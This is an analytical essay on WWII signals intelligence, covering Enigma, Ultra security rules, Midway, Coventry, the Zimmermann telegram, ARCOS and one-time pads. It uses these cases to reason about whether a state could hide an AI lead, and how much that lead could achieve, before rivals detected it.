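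The navy eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read its submarine ciphers for a short time in 1943. It thought they could have done so only by obtaining all the cipher material and a codeword known to an officer on board. It had therefore recognized that the Allies had held a lead, but it greatly underestimated the size of that lead and was largely wrong about how they had read the ciphers.

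### Why the inquiries failed

Ratcliff explains that Enigma had so many possible settings that it looked extremely secure to people used to punched cards and tabulators. German experts who studied the machine concluded that an attacker would need about 30 messages enciphered at the same setting, and that the plugboard would withstand every attack they knew. But a codebreaker with a crib (a known or guessed piece of the original message) did not need that many. The armed services would not let the experts examine real traffic, so they had little chance of noticing how many cribs there were, and they judged Enigma's security as if its operators used it perfectly.

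Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, show that Germany had talented cryptologists. Otto Buggisch, a mathematician in the army's cipher service, listed five weaknesses of Enigma for Allied interrogators, who never told him that the Allies had broken it. American reviewers thought that correcting any one of them might have kept the machine secure. But such experts struggled to get anyone to listen. When they warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, the signals staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far with those systems. The German military apparently could not imagine a government spending as much on codebreaking as Britain and the United States did.

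Hans-Joachim Frowein's work for the German navy suggests how much difference a serious inquiry could have made. In July 1944 the navy told Frowein, a young lieutenant who knew nothing about Enigma, to test the machine's security. He started with two officers and ten men, and within six months he had found an attack that needed a crib of 25 letters (Meyer says 50). The navy gave him a medal and ordered changes to the rotors, but the changes came too late to matter.

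The evidence was also scattered. Germany had six major cryptologic organizations, which cooperated very little. The army officer who received the captured Polish papers was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, his counterpart at the armed forces high command, and never let him see the decrypts. Even after the war, Fenner would not state as fact that the Poles had succeeded. The navy apparently did not know of the Polish affair, although Meyer also records that naval representatives attended some of the interrogations. The high command never heard about the agent in Washington because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted the sharing of secrets.

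Because the clues were in different offices, each office could reasonably dismiss its own. As a hypothetical example, suppose an investigator starts with a 5 percent suspicion that the enemy is reading Enigma, and that the Polish decrypts, the August meetings and the agent's report are each four times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. One of these clues would raise the suspicion to 17 percent, and all three, if they were independent, would raise it to 77 percent.

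Betrayal and radar were also believable explanations, because the Allies did have excellent radar and the Germans did catch agents and find taps on their telephone lines. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* examines several of the navy's inquiries and finds that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. They blamed Allied agents and, most of all, superior radar and location technology. The army mostly suspected a treacherous cipher clerk. In 1944 it worked out that such a clerk could give away a day's key by choosing just five message settings in a prearranged way, and that an elaborate codebreaking machine could exploit such lapses. The machine it imagined resembled the bombe, but the army saw it mainly as a tool for exploiting treachery.

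### What the Germans changed, and what they trusted

Even so, the Germans took many precautions. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer banned sending operational orders by radio, and Rommel's orders went to North Africa by undersea cable. In 1943 the Germans removed the labels that showed which network's key a message used. Units in Italy had instructions to send secret material by teleprinter and to use Enigma only in exceptional cases. For the Ardennes offensive of 1944, couriers carried the operational orders while the radios stayed silent.

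Several planned improvements to Enigma could have ended the Allies' success in reading it. The manufacturer had a rotor with adjustable turnover points ready for production in February 1943, but the authorities put off a decision because they still considered the machine secure. They eventually ordered 12,000 of the rotors, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

Meyer concludes that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew about a large, mechanized attack on Enigma, but this seems too strong. Most of their measures make equal sense as defences against spies and the capture of documents, and Meyer concedes that they never made the simple changes that would have stopped the codebreakers. He does make a good case against the wartime doctrine that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success will destroy it. The Germans knew from 1939 that Enigma had been broken before, yet the Allies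 went on reading it until 1945.

The Germans did not doubt the security of Tunny, their teleprinter cipher. They had found no decrypts, and no agent had warned them. Meyer argues that their confidence in a machine depended much more on whether they knew of a capture or a break than on skilled analysis. After losing a different model of teleprinter machine in North Africa, they banned that model for secret messages, even though it was much harder to break than Tunny.

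The British also gave the Germans fewer clues about Tunny. Decrypts took about a week to produce, so they rarely led to a sudden attack that might arouse suspicion. Commanders who received Ultra were told that Enigma was a source because they might not have trusted the intelligence otherwise, but they didn't need to be told about Tunny. Meyer estimates that fewer than 100 people knew what intelligence Tunny was producing. But he exaggerates when he contrasts the Germans' neglect of Tunny with their constant tightening of Enigma. Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025) recounts that in the weeks after the Normandy landings, the Germans told Tunny operators to change certain wheel patterns daily instead of monthly.

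### A warning without evidence

Japan received a more direct warning than any the Germans had. It sent its most secret diplomatic messages in a machine cipher that the Americans called Purple and had broken in 1940. In the spring of 1941 German officials told Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, that the United States was almost certainly reading the messages of the Japanese embassy in Washington. Kichisaburo Nomura, the ambassador in Washington, asked Tokyo how the Germans knew.

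In a decrypt released by the NSA, the foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, replied on 7 May that the Germans had heard it from a "fairly reliable" source but refused to say why they thought it practically certain. He sent this reply in Purple, and the US Navy translated it.

Japan kept using Purple until the end of the war. Its officials considered the cipher unbreakable, and many of them later preferred to believe that somebody had betrayed it. The Germans made their warning easier to dismiss by protecting their source, because Tokyo could not check the claim or tell what needed repair.

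### How the Allies found their own leak

The British and American navies shared Naval Cypher No. 3 for messages about Atlantic convoys. German naval codebreakers were reading part of it and passing convoy positions to German submarines. The Allies discovered this because they were reading the submarines' orders.

*Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a US Navy account, describes the investigation. In February 1943 American analysts noticed that submarines had shifted their patrol lines at the last minute, as if they knew that a convoy had changed course. It happened again in March. The Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn east, and the next day German headquarters told a group of submarines to form a line for a north-eastbound convoy. Six and a half hours later, before they could form it, headquarters sent them east at high speed. No submarine report in between could explain the change.

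This was still only a suspicion, much like the Germans' after the August meetings. Analysts found proof in May, when they decrypted a German order giving the position of another convoy, HX 237. The position was within about two nautical miles of the one in an Allied message for the same moment. The analysts had needed special access to their own navy's convoy files to compare the two, because Allied secrecy had kept the two sets of messages apart.

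British investigators reached the same conclusion, and the Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June, fifteen weeks after the first written warning. It took that long even though the investigators could read much of what the enemy was sending. After the change, the US Navy found only two more confirmed leaks, both that autumn.

The German navy had tried to prevent this. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking section, OP-20-G, quotes a German rule that allowed the navy to transmit information from decrypts only in the most exceptional circumstances, and only if it was reworded and made no reference to its source. The Americans thought they might never have been able to prove the leak if the Germans had followed the rule more carefully.

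Germany had no comparable view of Allied secrets, because the Allies sent Ultra in ciphers that the Germans could not read. Ratcliff reports that in 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval codebreaking, was still arguing that if the Allies had broken Enigma, the Allied signals his service deciphered would have shown it. But those signals did not carry Ultra, so the lack of evidence in them did not prove that Enigma was secure.

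### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of a secret American bomb project from a gap in published research. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet bomb project.

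Flyorov correctly inferred from the silence in American journals that the United States was working on a bomb, but silence was weaker evidence than a decrypt. Many American physicists had left their old subjects to work on radar, which would also have reduced the number of papers. The inference was convincing because fission had disappeared from the journals just after it had become important. Flyorov still could not tell how large the American project was or which designs it was pursuing. Soviet spies, who had been sending documents about the British bomb effort since 1941, were far more useful for that. It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter influenced Stalin's decision to start a programme in 1942.

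### What outsiders can see of an AI lead

An AI project is much harder to hide than a codebreaking bureau. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and it needs buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. But most of these visible signs are evidence of effort, which is an imperfect guide to how far ahead the leader is.

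| What outsiders can observe | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | Roughly how much computing the leader has | What the computers are doing |
| Chip purchases | How fast that computing will grow | How efficient the training methods are |
| Hiring and publication | Which subjects the leader is working on | Whether the work has succeeded |
| Released models | A minimum for the leader's ability | Anything the leader has not released |

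A lack of publications is a weaker clue now than it was for Flyorov, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their training methods to themselves. A sudden change would be a stronger clue, for instance if a company's best-known researchers all stopped speaking at conferences.

Estimates based on computing power can also be badly wrong. Suppose a laboratory secretly finds a way to train models four times as efficiently. Its data centres look the same and use the same electricity, but they now do the work of four times as many. A satellite also could not distinguish computers answering customers' questions from identical ones running thousands of automated AI researchers.

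Rivals can test released models and partly copy them through distillation, but the newest model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it. If a company holds each model back for six months and capability doubles every year, the hidden model is about 1.4 times as capable as the public one. If progress accelerates to sixteenfold a year, the same six-month delay makes it four times as capable, so an acceleration that felt gradual to the staff could shock outsiders.

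### Could a state build AGI in secret?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide a superintelligence project from China, which could monitor its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. They point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Extreme security might also put off talented researchers, and it would concentrate the work in a few places, making the project easier to destroy in a single attack. A secret commercial project would also have to raise huge sums from investors without showing them its best product.

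For these reasons, rivals would probably notice a large AI project, but they might not know that it was ahead. Most of the construction could be finished before the rapid progress began, and a government could fund the work, or a company could fund it by selling weaker models. If AI systems did most of the research, few people would need to know about it. The developer could monitor everything the AI systems wrote, confine them to an internal network and erase their memories, none of which it could do to human staff. This assumes that the developer controls the AI systems, since systems that didn't reliably obey might not keep secrets either.

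An employee might still announce that an AI had begun to transform AI research. But after years of exaggerated claims about AI, a rival government could dismiss an announcement made without documents or a demonstration as easily as Tokyo dismissed the warning about Purple. The government might also make the opposite mistake and take a new data centre and a quiet research team for a breakthrough.

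A state probably could not hide that it was trying to build AGI, but it might well hide its success for some months. Ultra had to stay secret for years to be worth the effort, whereas a fast-growing AI lead might need only months of secrecy. A rival that suspected the lead would need time to be sure, and would then have to catch up, steal the technology or sabotage the project. The Allies took fifteen weeks to act on their suspicions about Naval Cypher No. 3. An AI leader whose capability grew sixteenfold a year would more than double it in that time.

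## How much can a secret lead achieve before it is exposed?

A government faces two limits in using a secret lead. Acting on the secret may expose it, and knowing what an enemy will do is little help without forces that can respond. During the Second World War, the Allies took great care not to reveal what they knew, and they sometimes lacked the forces to act on it.

### The rules for using Ultra

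The US War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) set out common rules for American and British forces in the Pacific and Asia. Under these rules, a brief tactical advantage was "not sufficient ground for taking any risk of compromising the source". Nobody could attack a ship or land target that Ultra had revealed unless a reconnaissance flight, or some other suitable cover, gave the enemy a different explanation for the attack. Officers briefing pilots could mention only details that might have come from another source. Orders to lower units could never contain the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation if Ultra was the only source for it.

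Normally only headquarters at army level or above received Ultra, and only the commander, the chief of staff and a few senior officers there could see it. Special security officers deciphered the messages, delivered them by hand and later collected and destroyed the copies. The rules also discouraged commanders from posting anyone who had known the secret where the enemy might capture him.

Disguising the source made the intelligence less precise and therefore less useful. A document released by the NSA gives sample wordings for passing intercepts on to troops. In one example, an intercept shows that an enemy attack has been delayed by two hours, but the troops are told that reconnaissance has found a large enemy concentration and that they should prepare for an attack within three hours.

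Officers who receive intelligence under a false source might also not believe it. Early in the war the British passed off their best decrypts as reports from secret agents. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a secret post-war review for the US Communications Intelligence Board, records the British codebreaker John Tiltman's recollection of how officers who had not been told the real source reacted. Some guessed it and used the reports carelessly, while others threw them away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

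The Mediterranean was the most successful case. At times Allied forces sank 40 to 60 percent of the ships sailing for North Africa. According to Hinsley, an aircraft or submarine had to sight each ship before it was attacked and send a sighting signal that the enemy could intercept. The crews making the sightings did not know they had been sent there deliberately. The Germans and Italians concluded that the British had 400 submarines there, when they had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had three aircraft.

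Ultra was harder to conceal in the Atlantic, because the British mainly used it there to steer convoys away from submarines. The Germans could see that they had more submarines at sea and were finding fewer convoys, and reconnaissance flights could not explain that. So the British told their airmen to boast, if captured, about a miraculous radar that could detect submerged submarines hundreds of miles away. They also let captured submariners write home from prison camp. This helps explain why German investigators were so ready to blame radar.

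Late in the war, cover became less necessary in some places. Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the German lines every day, so when a decrypt showed that a division was assembling in one of them, the air staff could add it to the next list of targets and give little away.

### The Zimmermann telegram

Governments sometimes want to publish a secret without revealing how they obtained it. In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, telegraphed a proposal that Mexico join the German side if the United States entered the war against Germany. In return, Germany would support Mexico's recovery of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section, intercepted the telegram and decoded enough of it to see that it might bring the Americans into the war.

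According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, Britain had to keep the Germans from learning that it had broken their codes, and keep the Americans from learning that it was monitoring their diplomatic cable, which had carried the Zimmermann Telegram. It also had to convince the Americans that the telegram was real. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, in an older code that the British were willing to lose. British agents bribed a telegraph employee in Mexico for a copy. If the Germans looked for a leak, the published text would point them to Mexico.

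The Americans added their own cover story. The US Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram* explains that the government got the coded version from Western Union's office in Washington and sent it to London, where an American embassy official deciphered it with keys from Room 40. The United States could then say it had obtained the telegram itself and refuse to say more, supposedly to protect people's lives. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, describes two British lies about the source, one for the American government and one for the public.

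Newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March. Two days later Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine, which greatly helped the British, and on 6 April the United States declared war. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017) reports that some people still question the telegram's authenticity, but Zimmermann's admission makes this hard to take seriously. The telegram's effect is more debatable. Germany had already resumed sinking ships without warning, and the Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), reviewing a book by the historian Thomas Boghardt, describes the telegram as the trigger for American entry but not its cause.

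Britain gave up one ageing code and kept its better sources. It was much less careful in 1927, when ministers quoted Soviet telegrams in public after the raid on the trading company ARCOS.

### When is a secret worth risking?

A simple rule covers these choices. Use the secret only if

gain from acting now > probability of exposure × future value of the secret.

Suppose a codebreaking bureau expects its decrypts to save another 500 ships if the enemy never finds out, and a proposed operation has a 2 percent chance of giving the secret away. The expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = 10 ships, so the operation must save more than 10 ships to be worthwhile. For scale, Hinsley estimates that Ultra saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941.

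Cover reduces the probability that an operation will expose the secret. If a sighting flight cuts that risk from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the operation need only save more than one ship to be worthwhile. But small risks accumulate, and after 34 operations with a 2 percent risk each, the secret has only about an even chance of having survived.

*The Rational Timing of Surprise*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), treated cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as versions of the same problem, in which the owner must decide whether to risk them now or save them for something more important. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applied a similar model to secret ways into a rival's computers. It defines stealth, *S*, as the chance that the secret will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and persistence, *P*, as the chance that it will still work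 next year if the owner leaves it alone.

The difference, *P* − *S*, is the added risk that comes from using the secret. If *V* is the value of a secret that still works, and *w* is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit today, the owner should act when the present stakes are greater than

*w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

This is the same rule, with one improvement. It does not blame the operation for a loss that would probably have happened anyway.

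Axelrod and Iliev use a die to illustrate when the owner of a secret should use it. Each year's roll, from 1 to 6, sets the stakes for that year, and a benefit next year counts for 90 percent as much as the same benefit this year. If an unused secret never expires, but using it carries a 50 percent risk of losing it, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. If an unused secret has only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year, the owner should use it at once, whatever the roll. If the six faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that the highest stakes are much larger than the rest, the owner of the secret that never expires should wait for a 16 or 32.

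Wartime staffs could not calculate any of these numbers with confidence, but they knew three things that favored patience: Ultra would probably last if they were careful, the enemy could end it quickly, and a few campaigns mattered much more than the rest.

The Allies also used decrypts in ways that carried very little risk of exposure, because they did not have to attack anything that only a codebreaker could have found. By reading the Abwehr's messages, the British caught arriving German spies, turned some into double agents and checked whether Berlin believed their false reports. The historian Harold Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, considers deception the activity that depended most completely on Ultra. Planners could also use decrypts to choose a landing beach.

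### Midway and Yamamoto

The United States took larger risks in the Pacific. In May 1942 its naval codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japan's main naval code and knew that a big operation was coming against a place the Japanese called AF. They suspected AF was Midway, a small American base in the middle of the ocean. To check, they had Midway announce in an unencrypted radio message that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of fresh water.

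Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, placed his three available aircraft carriers north-east of Midway. On 4 June their aircraft caught the Japanese by surprise, and Japan lost four carriers to America's one. By the exposure rule, acting on the intelligence was an easy decision, because four of the six large carriers with which Japan had begun the war were at stake. Nimitz still needed three carriers, and his pilots needed a good deal of luck, to turn the intelligence into a victory.

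The secret nearly got out through an American newspaper. On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known about the Japanese plan in advance, and listed Japanese ships in detail. Its reporter had seen a secret dispatch while travelling on a Navy transport. The government began a prosecution, which drew more attention to the story. The grand jury declined to indict anyone after the Navy refused to explain why the article was so damaging. At the end of August a congressman said in the House that the Navy had broken the Japanese code. Japan did change its code that summer, and some American officers blamed the *Tribune*, but there is no good evidence that anyone in Tokyo had noticed the leak.

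The killing of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's fleet, is much harder to judge. In April 1943 the Americans decrypted his timetable for an inspection tour. Nimitz asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had anyone as good to replace him, and the officer said no. On 18 April sixteen American fighters flew more than 400 miles low over the sea, met Yamamoto's aircraft over the island of Bougainville and shot it down.

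The operation could hardly have looked more like the result of a decrypt. The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had reported the flight, and they sent more patrols to the area so that the first would look less unusual. Japan went on using the code system. That does not prove the decision was right, because a gamble with a 20 percent chance of disaster succeeds four times out of five. The gain was the death of one man, however able, in a war that Japan was already losing.

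### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is that Winston Churchill let Coventry burn. On the night of 14 November 1940, about 300 German bombers attacked the city and killed more than 500 people. Frederick Winterbotham, who had helped run the distribution of Ultra, claimed in a 1974 memoir that he had telephoned Downing Street that afternoon with the name of the target. Later writers added that Churchill had kept quiet to protect the source.

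The records contradict this. Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert (2008) shows that Enigma decrypts had revealed a coming raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, but not its target. Air intelligence expected an attack on London or the surrounding area. On the 14th Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest report. He had his driver turn back because he did not want to be away while the capital was under attack, and he spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof waiting for bombers that never came.

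Some clues had pointed to Coventry. An Air Ministry note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"* records that a prisoner had told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham. According to the International Churchill Society (2009), R. V. Jones, a scientist in air intelligence, received a decrypt early on 12 November that named Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. It did not mention Moonlight Sonata, and nobody connected the two. Jones, who received copies of the same decrypts as Winterbotham, denied that any message had named the target on the afternoon of the raid.

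The British also did what they could to defend Coventry. They had issued orders for a counter-plan at three that morning. When German radio beams showed that the city was the target, they bombed the attackers' airfields, put about a hundred fighters in the air and activated plans to rush in fire engines from nearby towns. The beams gave them a reason to act unrelated to Enigma, so defending the city put Ultra at very little risk. The defence failed because the warning was vague and night fighters in 1940 could seldom find a bomber.

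### Knowledge without the means to use it

Decrypts gave the British full details of the German plan for the May 1941 attack on Crete in good time, but they still lost the island. Many of the defenders had just escaped from Greece without their heavy weapons, and the last British fighter aircraft left the island the day before German parachutists landed. The Germans captured the airfield at Maleme and flew in reinforcements.

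Ultra did help the defenders inflict such heavy losses on the German parachutists during the invasion that Germany never again tried an airborne landing on that scale. At the time, people at Bletchley Park felt strongly that the commanders had wasted their work. Hinsley, who was there, later thought this judgment was possibly unfair.

The first limit may also have played a part. The son of General Bernard Freyberg, the commander on Crete, later claimed that the secrecy rules had prevented the general from moving troops to Maleme because no other source had confirmed the threat. Other historians think he misread good intelligence from a decrypt and held troops back to meet a landing from the sea.

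The war over Rommel's supply ships is a cleaner test, because the decrypts continued while the forces changed. In late 1941 the British read the Italian shipping cipher, and the share of supply ships they sank rose from 20 to 50 percent. Germany then sent more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean and neutralized Malta, the base for many of the attacks. The British still knew about the sailings but could do little about them. Once they had resupplied Malta, they could act on the information again, and they sank 45 percent of the cargo that sailed in October 1942.

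Pearl Harbor shows a different gap between knowing and acting. The United States was reading Japan's Purple messages and called the resulting intelligence Magic. By early December 1941 the decrypts made it clear that a break in relations was close, although none mentioned an attack on Hawaii. The best clue was a September message in which Tokyo told its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report the ships in each. Washington never passed it to the commanders in Hawaii. On the morning of the attack, General George Marshall sent them a warning by commercial telegraph, but it arrived after the bombing.

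Congress blamed the disaster at Pearl Harbor partly on excessive secrecy. The investigating committee complained, in a passage quoted in USCIB's review, that Washington had valued having broken the codes more than "the information obtained from decoded traffic". Many officials who needed Magic did not know it existed. The forces in Hawaii had radar, guns and several hundred aircraft, but on 7 December nobody had told them to expect an air raid. Even a precise warning might not have saved the fleet. Nimitz later argued that if the battleships had sailed out to meet six Japanese carriers, they might have sunk in deep water, where nobody could have raised them or rescued so many of their crews.

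These cases also explain why Ultra was so valuable against submarines in 1941. A convoy can avoid an ambush just by changing course. In March 1943 the submarines became too numerous to avoid, so the Allies had to fight them. That required escorts, long-range aircraft, better radar and small carriers as well as decrypts.

### Did Ultra shorten the war?

Hinsley told a Cambridge audience in 1993 that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe, the Mediterranean and the Atlantic by "not less than two years and probably by four years", but he rejected the claim that it had won the war. Britain got through the first year and a half with little help from Ultra, the Soviet Union survived the German invasion, and the United States joined the war at the end of 1941. He thought those three powers together would eventually have beaten Germany.

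The estimate of two to four years comes from imagining the war without Ultra, one campaign at a time:

1. In the summer of 1942 Rommel would have taken Egypt, and Malta would have fallen too. General Claude Auchinleck, who commanded the defence, believed at the time that only Ultra had kept Rommel out of Cairo.
2. The Allies would then have needed at least another year to clear North Africa, which they actually did in May 1943. If they had given up on the Mediterranean instead, they would have tried to invade France sooner.
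3. Without Ultra in 1941 and again in the winter of 1942–43, submarines would have sunk so much shipping that the Allies could not have assembled an invasion force by 1944.
4. By 1945 Germany would have finished its coastal defences and would have had V-weapons, jets and a new type of submarine in service. The invasion might have had to wait until 1946, and the advance through France and Germany would have been slower.

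The Allies also learned from Ultra what forces they would face in Normandy. Before they sailed, they had located 58 German divisions in the west with only two significant mistakes.

The first step is well supported, because contemporary records show what the decrypts contained and what the commanders did with them. The later steps are weaker, since each depends on the ones before it and on both sides otherwise behaving much as they did. If the Allies had been losing in the Atlantic, they would probably have moved escorts and aircraft from the Pacific. Hinsley accepted that this might have reduced the delay, but thought that even an invasion in the spring of 1945 would have failed or had to wait.

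Someone in the Cambridge audience raised the most damaging objection, the atomic bomb. The United States had one ready in the summer of 1945, only months after Germany surrendered. Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, yet he thought the chance of its use against Germany would have been quite high. His reply isn't convincing, because the bomb project did not depend on Ultra, so a history without Ultra should still include it. If a few bombs had ended the war in Europe by the end of 1945, Ultra would have shortened it by less than a year. The Soviet army is another problem for the estimate, since it might have reached Berlin without any landing in Normandy. Hinsley said he could not tell whether it would have.

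Hinsley was sometimes more cautious. According to his biographer Richard Langhorne (2017), in *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, he thought the war would certainly have lasted one more year without Ultra and perhaps two. Deutsch doubted that anyone could estimate this precisely. Ultra often worked on one front while failing on another, and much of its benefit came from teaching commanders over several years how their opponents thought, which nobody can measure.

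The evidence supports little more than the claim that one of the best intelligence advantages in history shortened the war by at least some months, and possibly years. Even on the highest estimate, it changed the war's length and death toll, while the outcome depended on the two sides' economies and armies.

### Which limits would apply to AI?

The first limit would apply to some uses of an AI lead and hardly at all to others.

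| Use of an AI lead | Does using it risk losing it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster economic growth | No | Energy, materials, factories |
| Better weapons | Only slowly, as rivals copy or counter them | Factories, trained forces |
| Secret access to a rival's computers | Yes, once the rival finds and closes the way in | A route into the network |
| Foreknowledge of a rival's plans | Yes, if the response looks too well informed | Forces that can respond |

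An AI lead that produced a larger economy or better weapons would be far more usable than Ultra was, because the leader would not have to hold back as the Allies did.

Secret cyber access is the nearest modern equivalent of a broken cipher. Axelrod and Iliev discuss Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four unknown software flaws, and waiting was risky because somebody might have found and repaired any of them. The worm made some centrifuges run too fast in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it avoided detection for 17 months. In their model, immediate use is the best choice for a weapon with low persistence and good stealth when the stakes are high, and the attackers apparently did use Stuxnet immediately. It disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and delayed Iran by perhaps six months.

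AI could change this calculation by making secrets replaceable. If the Allies had lost the ability to read Enigma messages, they might not have regained it during the war. If an AI system can find a new way into the same network within a week, the leader loses only a week's access when the old one is closed, and can attack much more freely. A burst of such attacks would still reveal that the leader had an unusual ability, and the rival could respond by disconnecting its most important systems or retaliating.

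### Could AGI build what it lacks?

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist who studies war, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the second limit would hold back even a very intelligent machine. Weisiger points out that capable enemies avoid being predictable, so no strategy wins every time. Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army surrounded. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Breaking through a well-prepared defence also brings heavy losses, and even the best planner can only reduce them.

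Weisiger thinks speed would help more, for example by letting AGI coordinate swarms of drones faster than people could react. But in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and both lose equipment very quickly. An army run by AGI would therefore need constant resupply, and how much its factories could produce would limit what it could do. A rival with less advanced AI could also get much of the benefit of speed.

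He argues that an AGI would have no reliable way to hack a computer that is cut off from outside networks. Stuxnet did get into Natanz on a flash drive, but Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations without reaching the critical equipment, which was on isolated networks. Isolation makes an attack slower and less certain to succeed, and an attacker who wants to disable a whole country at once needs to be certain that the attack will work.

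One objection to Weisiger is that an AGI that runs factories and designs robots could, in principle, build whatever forces were missing, whereas Bletchley's codebreakers could not manufacture fighters for Crete. The objection is serious because Weisiger mostly treats AGI as a better general fighting with roughly today's equipment, although he allows that its military benefits could be significant, especially in the longer term.

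Whether the reply works depends on how much the factories can grow before the lead ends. Suppose the leader needs a hundred times its present output of drones. If output doubles every year, that takes more than six and a half years, far longer than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure. If it doubles every three months, it takes about 20 months. Growth that fast would need robots to build most of the new factories, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. It would also rely heavily on the assumption of control, since the leader would be handing its arms industry to its AI. Rivals could watch the construction by satellite, so they would have most of those 20 months to react.

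Disarming a nuclear rival is the hardest test of what a secret lead could achieve. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike while warheads are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. An AGI might design better sensors and interceptors, but they would have to be nearly perfect. If a rival had 300 warheads and the leader could destroy or intercept 99 percent of them, three would still arrive. The leader would also have to rely on a system it had never tested against the rival's real forces, because such a test would start a war.

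## What ended the intelligence monopolies, and why did some last for decades?

The Allies were still reading Enigma when Germany surrendered. Some other codebreaking leads ended when the government that held them revealed them to win a political argument, and a spy probably betrayed at least one. The longest lead lasted almost fifty years, and it depended more on owning the company that made the cipher machines than on skilled codebreaking.

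### The British books of 1923

Britain closed Room 40 after the First World War and sealed its records. In 1923 Winston Churchill, who had been in charge of the Admiralty when the war began, published the first part of *The World Crisis*. It revealed that the Russians had recovered a German naval codebook from a wrecked cruiser in 1914 and given it to the British. The Royal Navy's official history of the war also discussed codebreaking.

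According to *Why Some Intel Should Remain Secret* (2018), a post for a university cryptography course, the Germans didn't know their wartime ciphers had been broken until British books revealed it. This can't have been true of all of them, because an NSA paper on Room 40 records that German diplomats came to the Paris peace conference with new, unbreakable ciphers. The German navy took longer, adopting a version of Enigma in 1926, and the army followed in 1928. The British books gave the navy a strong reason to change its ciphers, though it might eventually have bought Enigma anyway, since the machine had already been on sale for several years.

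The disclosure did Britain little harm at the time, because Germany had hardly any fleet left to read about. The harm came in the next war, when Britain struggled for a long time to read naval Enigma. But the machine the Germans chose was breakable. Learning that their old codes were weak had not shown them whether the replacement was strong.

### ARCOS

Britain's ability to read Soviet diplomatic ciphers survived two disclosures, but a third ended it. By 1920 British codebreakers, helped by a cryptanalyst who had once worked for the tsar, were reading Moscow's telegrams to its delegation in London. That August the government gave some of the telegrams to newspapers to show that Moscow was subsidizing a left-wing daily. In May 1923 the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, quoted more telegrams in a protest note to the Soviet government. The Soviets changed their ciphers, and the British broke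 the new ones.

On 12 May 1927 police raided the London offices of the Soviet trading company ARCOS, looking for a stolen military document, but did not find it. The cabinet still wanted to break off relations with Moscow and needed evidence, so on 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons. Other ministers quoted more two days later. Moscow then moved its diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, and the British could read almost none of its important diplomatic messages for the rest of the interwar period.

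The lead had lasted about seven years. By the exposure rule in the previous section, the government made a very bad decision when it gave up a continuing source for one afternoon's debate. But ministers had already used the source twice and kept it, so they may have thought the codebreakers would recover again.

### Why one-time pads are unbreakable

A one-time pad is a set of pages of random digits, with one copy for the sender and one for the recipient. A Soviet clerk first used a codebook to turn the words of a message into numbers. The clerk then added the pad's digits to those numbers one at a time, without carrying, so that 8 + 3 gave 1. The recipient subtracted the same digits. Each page could be used safely for only one message.

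Suppose that the codebook has 318 for "attack" and 902 for "retreat", and that an eavesdropper intercepts 471. The sender might have added the pad digits 163 to "attack". But the pad digits 579 would have turned "retreat" into the same 471. Every possible three-digit message has exactly one pad that would produce 471, and because the digits are random, all of these pads are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore knows no more about the content than before:

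P(message | intercepted text) = P(message).

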